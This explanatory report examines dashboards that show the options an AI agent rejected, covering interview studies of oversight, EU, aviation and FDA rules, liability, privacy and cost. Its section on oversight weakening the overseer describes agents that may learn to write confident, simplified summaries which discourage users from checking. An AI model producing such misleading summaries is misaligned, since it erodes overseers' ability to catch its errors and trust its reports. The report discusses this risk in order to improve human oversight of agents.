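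Some of the Atlas interviewees had built their own tools to recover this kind of information. One asked the agent to draw the session's history with clickable decision points, and another made a table by hand to compare the evidence for different hypotheses. The time they spent on this is stronger evidence of demand than a favourable answer in an interview.

### One researcher's 80%

One of the 12 researchers, a computational neuroscientist, worked with an agent that sometimes listed several possible decisions with a reason for each. The neuroscientist estimated that they followed the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time, but nobody checked which recommendations were good.

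Suppose the top recommendation is right in 85 of 100 decisions and the researcher follows it in 80. That 80% rate could reflect very careful or very poor judgement.

| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 80 | 65 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 15 | 0 |

At best, the list of options lets the researcher catch every mistake, and at worst it only leads them to spoil 20 good decisions. The 80% figure also can't show what the researcher would have done without the list. They might have accepted everything or refused to delegate the work at all.

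All 12 interviewees said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their question, and less when they couldn't. One had become less willing to hand over long tasks after a hidden decision caused problems. Showing alternatives could therefore lead people to delegate more to agents, which would help only if they could still tell good decisions from bad ones.

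### Watching the agent

Before building Sidecar, Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company about what they do while an agent works. Ten said they often watched it to catch errors. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder, but most found the agent's running record of its work impossible to follow. One person without a technical background described the usual response as "I basically trust it."

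By contrast, the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched agents work. The researchers suggest this was because the developers split their work into small tasks that the agents finished quickly. The two teams also asked different questions. Pu and colleagues asked people to recall their most recent waits, which would naturally bring up times they had sat watching.

When Sidecar's interviewees did notice a decision, they found it hard to think of another option, partly because they had to open a new tab that lacked the context of the task. They wanted help finding alternatives, but not an interface that demanded attention. One expected to react to prominent suggestions with "don't tell me what to do". This suggests that a dashboard should show the runner-up beside the agent's choice, without an alert unless the choice is unusually doubtful or hard to undo.

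The later Magentic-UI interviews included direct requests for alternatives. One participant wanted the agent to compare several options automatically, because users might not know which ones exist. In the first study, four people wanted to return to the step where something had gone wrong, change it and continue from there. Being able to do this would make the alternatives on a dashboard much more useful, since seeing a better choice doesn't help much if using it means repeating the whole run.

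The interviews for Atlas, Sidecar and the Magentic-UI studies were mainly with frequent users or employees of technology companies, and the same teams then designed interfaces for the problems they had heard about. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but they can't show how common they are among other users. They also can't establish that a missing display caused a particular error, so the teams' later experiments were necessary.

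### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents gradually make people worse at supervising them. Good oversight requires attention, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing. Agents produce more material than people can read, and they ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. As people do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills needed to notice a mistake.

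The argument builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. Automation leaves operators with the rare and difficult cases but takes away the routine practice that would prepare them for those cases. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that discourage checking.

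The proposed changes cover both software and working practices. An agent could ask people to record their own view before they see its recommendation, or offer several options at an important step instead of one to accept or reject. Employers could schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the task without AI, and plant errors to check whether anyone catches them.

Two studies support different parts of the argument. In the test with 1,053 people, those who had already answered many prompts caught fewer dangerous commands. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied found code harder to check when they had not written it, and one spent a long time just trying to change a font size.

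The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. A tester who stops reading after 50 prompts may be bored and could be just as alert the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on studies of other activities, such as an early one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Anthropic found that novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. This suggests that losing expertise would matter, but not that using agents causes the loss. Nobody has yet demonstrated the predicted feedback loop in a deployed agent.

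However, the developers set limits before the agent started, broke up large tasks and checked important code more carefully than prototypes. One developer read and approved every line of code going into a larger system. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, although people who found supervision difficult may have stopped using the product before they became experienced.

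Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. They respond to the suggestion that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that checking a search result is much easier than following a long plan while an agent carries it out. They reject the idea that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, partly because different users want different things. They partly accept that better tools would help, but argue that explanations can mislead people and that no display can cure the tiredness of a long shift.

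This last reply applies to a dashboard of rejected alternatives. Adding a runner-up to each of 50 prompts would double the material that a tired operator ignores. Anthropic lets a classifier handle most of the prompts, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for things that don't need human judgement. But a classifier that looks for dangerous actions would approve both route A and route B, because neither is dangerous in itself. The operator would still have to decide which route suits the cargo, but would have more attention for that decision without the routine approvals.

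An employer could test this by planting a few choices in which the runner-up is clearly better, then comparing how many of the planted choices operators catch with and without the routine prompts. To detect a lasting loss of skill, it would have to follow the same operators for months and test them without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff rather than improve the display.

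## What rules and guidelines require, and the costs of disclosure

The main European and US rules on supervising AI systems require companies to keep records, make a system's output understandable, or let a person override it, but they don't require a dashboard to show the options an agent rejected. A drone dashboard could make its output understandable by explaining route A's flight time and failure risk without mentioning B or C. It could also list all three routes and still be unclear, if operators can't interpret the scores. Showing rejected options can help a company comply, but it can usually comply without showing them.

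### The EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps keep an electricity grid safe. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation postponed them, taking effect six days before that date. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the requirements were delayed because companies needed technical standards and guidelines first.

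Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring and electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

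| Article | Main requirement | Example: software that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system automatically logs events relevant to risk and monitoring | The software records each ranking and any faults |
| 13 | The organisation using the system can interpret its output | The employer learns what a score means and how accurate it is |
| 14 | People can interpret, override and stop the system, and stay aware of overreliance | A recruiter can overrule the ranking |
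| 26 | The organisation assigns trained overseers and keeps the logs | The employer trains the recruiter and stores the logs for at least six months |
| 86 | People affected by a decision can get an explanation | An applicant can ask what part the software played |

None of these articles mentions rejected options. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the image that led to a match, but they need not include the second-closest match, which an investigator would want to see after a mistaken identification. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* advises engineers to log each system output with details about it. Such a log would contain the runner-up only if the developers chose to add it.

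The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its ability to explain its output. A general manual could contain much of this without explaining any particular decision.

The human oversight rules in the European Commission's *Article 14* are the best legal argument for showing alternatives. A recruiter can't sensibly overrule a ranking without knowing who else applied, and seeing a runner-up might make overreliance less likely. But the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so an employer could argue that training and an override button are enough.

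Regulators will also have to decide how to test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may not show whether oversight works, and experiments, which take more resources. A checklist could confirm that a dashboard has a panel showing the runner-up option, but only a test with planted errors would show whether the panel helps operators catch them.

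artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, but it covers only systems on the list of sensitive uses, whose high-risk classification starts in December 2027. It also gives the right to the affected person, so it would not put anything on the recruiter's screen.

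### Aviation rules and IEEE 7001

The medical drone falls under a separate part of the Act. Rather than applying the high-risk requirements directly to civil aviation, including drones, the EU takes them into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover both software that assists people and software that works with them as a team. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to connect these specifications to existing aviation regulations.

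EASA's earlier guidance, a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, goes further on alternatives. It recommends clear explanations with a suitable level of detail and, for the most collaborative systems, software that can propose alternative solutions and support its position. If a pilot rejected one airport, such a system could suggest another and explain why. But the second airport might be an option the software had not considered before, so following the recommendation wouldn't require showing alternatives the software had already rejected.

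IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard from 2021, grades transparency separately for different groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, the levels above zero are roughly as follows.

| Level | What the user gets | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | written information about how the system works | a manual on how the agent scores routes |
| 2 | interactive training | practice flights in a simulator |
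| 3 | an explanation of the latest action, on request | "A had the lowest total" |
| 4 | an answer about what the system would do in another situation | "If a failure meant a 24-hour delay, B would win" |
| 5 | continuous explanations that adapt to the user | a warning about the cargo before take-off |

Level 4 can reveal an alternative only if the operator thinks to ask the right question. The standard defines the levels but does not specify which one a product needs, so a customer who wants rejected options on screen should put that in the contract.

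### One recommendation or a list in medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closer to requiring a list. Under US law, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must use ordinary medical information rather than analyse images or signals. It must also support the professional's decision and let them review the basis for its recommendations.

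FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. Developers could therefore improve their chance of an exemption by showing several treatments. The law firm Frier Levitt describes criticism that this forced developers to add artificial choices where clinical guidelines supported a single treatment. Atlas's quota for deferred options may have had a similar effect.

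The FDA dropped the wording about a list in January 2026. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version dated 29 January, includes these examples.

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Ranks treatments for a known heart-rhythm disorder | can be exempt if it meets the other criteria |
| Recommends one antibiotic, where only one is clinically appropriate | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
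| Ranks possible diagnoses from a medical image | a device, because it analyses an image |
| Ranks depression treatments but withholds the full studies | a device, because the doctor can't check the basis |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | a device, because the decision is urgent and the output is specific |

A list is therefore neither required nor enough to qualify for the exemption. It contains the options the software offers, and the guidance doesn't require developers to include the ones the software removed, so it isn't a record of rejected alternatives.

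Under the guidance, software can present a single diagnosis when the others are "highly improbable", but the guidance sets no threshold, and the doctor may not be able to check that judgement. A doctor who sees only one diagnosis may not notice that the software excluded another for a bad reason. A short line such as "excluded: pneumonia, because the record shows a clear chest X-ray" would let the doctor spot an outdated record without adding an artificial choice.

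Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that single-answer software still fails the legal criterion, so FDA could later withdraw its leniency. The guidance is also non-binding. FDA is still working on its approach to generative AI. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft advice on it over the coming year.

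### Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's advice

Design guidelines are more direct about showing several options, but they mostly concern results for users to choose from. Google's *People + AI Guidebook* suggests showing several of the best answers instead of a confidence figure, especially when confidence is low. For example, a photo app might list New York, Tokyo and Los Angeles as possible locations for a picture. Google reasons that this prompts people to use their own judgement, and recommends user testing to decide how many answers to show.

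Apple's *Human Interface Guidelines* recommend options that are different and easy to tell apart. They advise against too many, because people have to evaluate each one, and suggest putting the most likely option first. For the drone, the advice about different options would favour showing A and B over two near-copies of A.

Both companies support this advice with reasoning and product examples rather than experiments on whether people catch an AI's errors. The experiments described earlier support it only partly. In Bansal and colleagues' study, explaining a second answer when the AI's confidence was low did not improve overall accuracy. Lists that ranked the most likely option first did not protect participants in the battlefield experiment when the automation was wrong.

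In 2019, Microsoft researchers condensed more than 150 recommendations into 18 guidelines and had 49 design practitioners check them against 20 products. The guidelines include making clear why a system did what it did and asking users what they want when their goal is uncertain. The study tested whether practitioners could understand and apply the guidelines, but not whether following them led to better decisions.

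### Records in court

A company that records rejected alternatives may create evidence against itself. Suppose a drone carrying the last unit of a rare blood type crashes on route A, and the log shows that the agent had found a route with a quarter of the risk but rejected it to save six minutes. A lawyer could use that log, with little other evidence, to make the decision look careless.

The log could make even a sensible policy look bad, because a court would see a single failure with a safer route listed beside it. Over 10,000 routine deliveries, route A would fail about 400 times and route B about 100 times. Using B for all of them would avoid 300 failures but add 60,000 minutes of flying. If each failure causes a 100-minute delay, those 300 failures add up to only 30,000 minutes, so A is the better policy.

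Courts already use this kind of data. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot software. An expert for the plaintiffs had recovered data from the car that Tesla had said it could not find.

The same records can help a company defend itself, for example by showing that the clinic had approved the rate for risk, or that B looked worse with the information available at take-off. Deleting records is also risky, because US courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it had a duty to preserve.

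Companies may also need the records to investigate accidents. Osborne Clarke explains that the amended AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents. They generally have 15 days to report one, or 10 if someone has died. A log that contains only "route A selected" would make it hard to find out whether the agent's rate for risk caused a crash.

### Blame for an operator who saw a better option

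Showing a rejected alternative can also shift blame to the operator. If B was on the screen, the company can argue that the operator should have chosen it, even if the operator had three seconds to decide and had already approved 200 routes that day. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

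A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*, suggests that the risk is real. Mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% when the radiologist had used no AI. The 73% share fell when jurors also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. The study tested reactions to an AI's finding rather than a rejected alternative, but jurors might react the same way to an operator who ignored a better option on a dashboard.

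Operators can be blamed even when a system hides the alternatives from them. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or another object. It alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator, whose phone had been streaming a television programme, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

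The operator never saw the competing classifications but still took the criminal blame. Because the car had recorded those classifications, investigators could explain the software's part in the crash. A fair log for the drone would also record when B appeared, how long the operator had to respond, and whether they were allowed to switch. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends that organisations document who the reviewer is, what authority they have, and what should trigger their intervention.

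### Personal data in the logs

Rejected alternatives can reveal more about people than the final choice. A diagnostic tool might consider HIV and rule it out, leaving a record of that sensitive suspicion in the patient's file. A hiring tool's record of its runner-up reveals an applicant who did not get the job. The longer a company keeps such entries, the more people a leak or court order can expose.

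In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case involving *The New York Times*. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments to users. The order to keep new logs ended in September, but in November the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the case.

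EU privacy law limits personal data to what a stated purpose requires. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs but makes it subject to data protection law, so the AI Act doesn't let employers keep everything. A hiring dashboard could show the recruiter the runner-up but store only a code for that candidate, the score and the reason for rejection in the long-term log.

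Privacy law can also support disclosure. A phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. The court suggested that it could be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result, much as the drone dashboard shows what would make B the better choice.

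### Trade secrets in reasoning text

AI companies may not want to publish a model's full reasoning, because competitors can learn from it or train their own models on it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw text and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A dashboard built on such a summary may leave out a rejected option, and the dashboard's designer can't check the summary against the raw text.

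Even a few scores can reveal how an agent works. If a screen shows that route A takes 20 minutes, has a 4% risk and scores 24, anyone can solve 20 + 4*r* = 24 and find that the agent counts each percentage point of risk as one minute. With five unknown weights, five sufficiently different routes would usually reveal them all.

This helps operators because the rate for risk is what they most need to check. A company can usually show the routes, the rate and the broken constraints without publishing its search method or the model's reasoning. The FDA's guidance recommends explaining the basis for a medical recommendation in plain language, whether or not the software is proprietary. Gonzalez and Newberger think the 2026 version makes this easier for companies with trade secrets, because it accepts a more general summary of the method.

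Companies can also disclose some information only to authorities. Under the AI Act, regulators can see a high-risk system's documentation, and its source code if other checks are not enough, but must keep both confidential. In the credit case, the EU court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. These arrangements help investigators and customers after a decision, but the operator still needs the relevant facts beforehand.

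### The computing cost of alternatives

Recording an alternative costs almost nothing if the agent has already scored it, but generating a new one with a language model can cost as much as the original answer. In its developer documentation, OpenAI warns that it charges for the text of every answer when customers request several at once, and advises requesting only one to minimise costs.

Running alternatives is more expensive when tasks are long. At $20 per research run, running nine versions, as in the Path Maps experiment, would cost $180. If the agent saves its state before an important choice three-quarters of the way through, finishing the run with a different choice might cost only $5.

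Whether that is worth paying depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a wrong choice costs $500 to fix, and showing the correct alternative lets the operator prevent half of these mistakes. If the agent is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the alternative saves an average of $250*p* per case (0.5 × $500 × *p*). A $5 alternative pays for itself when *p* is above 2%, and a full $20 run when *p* is above 8%. The true break-even points would be higher, because the calculation leaves out reading time and assumes the new run finds the right answer.

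A designer can therefore record existing alternatives routinely and generate new ones only for doubtful or expensive choices. For other choices, the dashboard can list the agent's assumptions, which requires no extra run. An operator who disagrees with an assumption can ask for an alternative.
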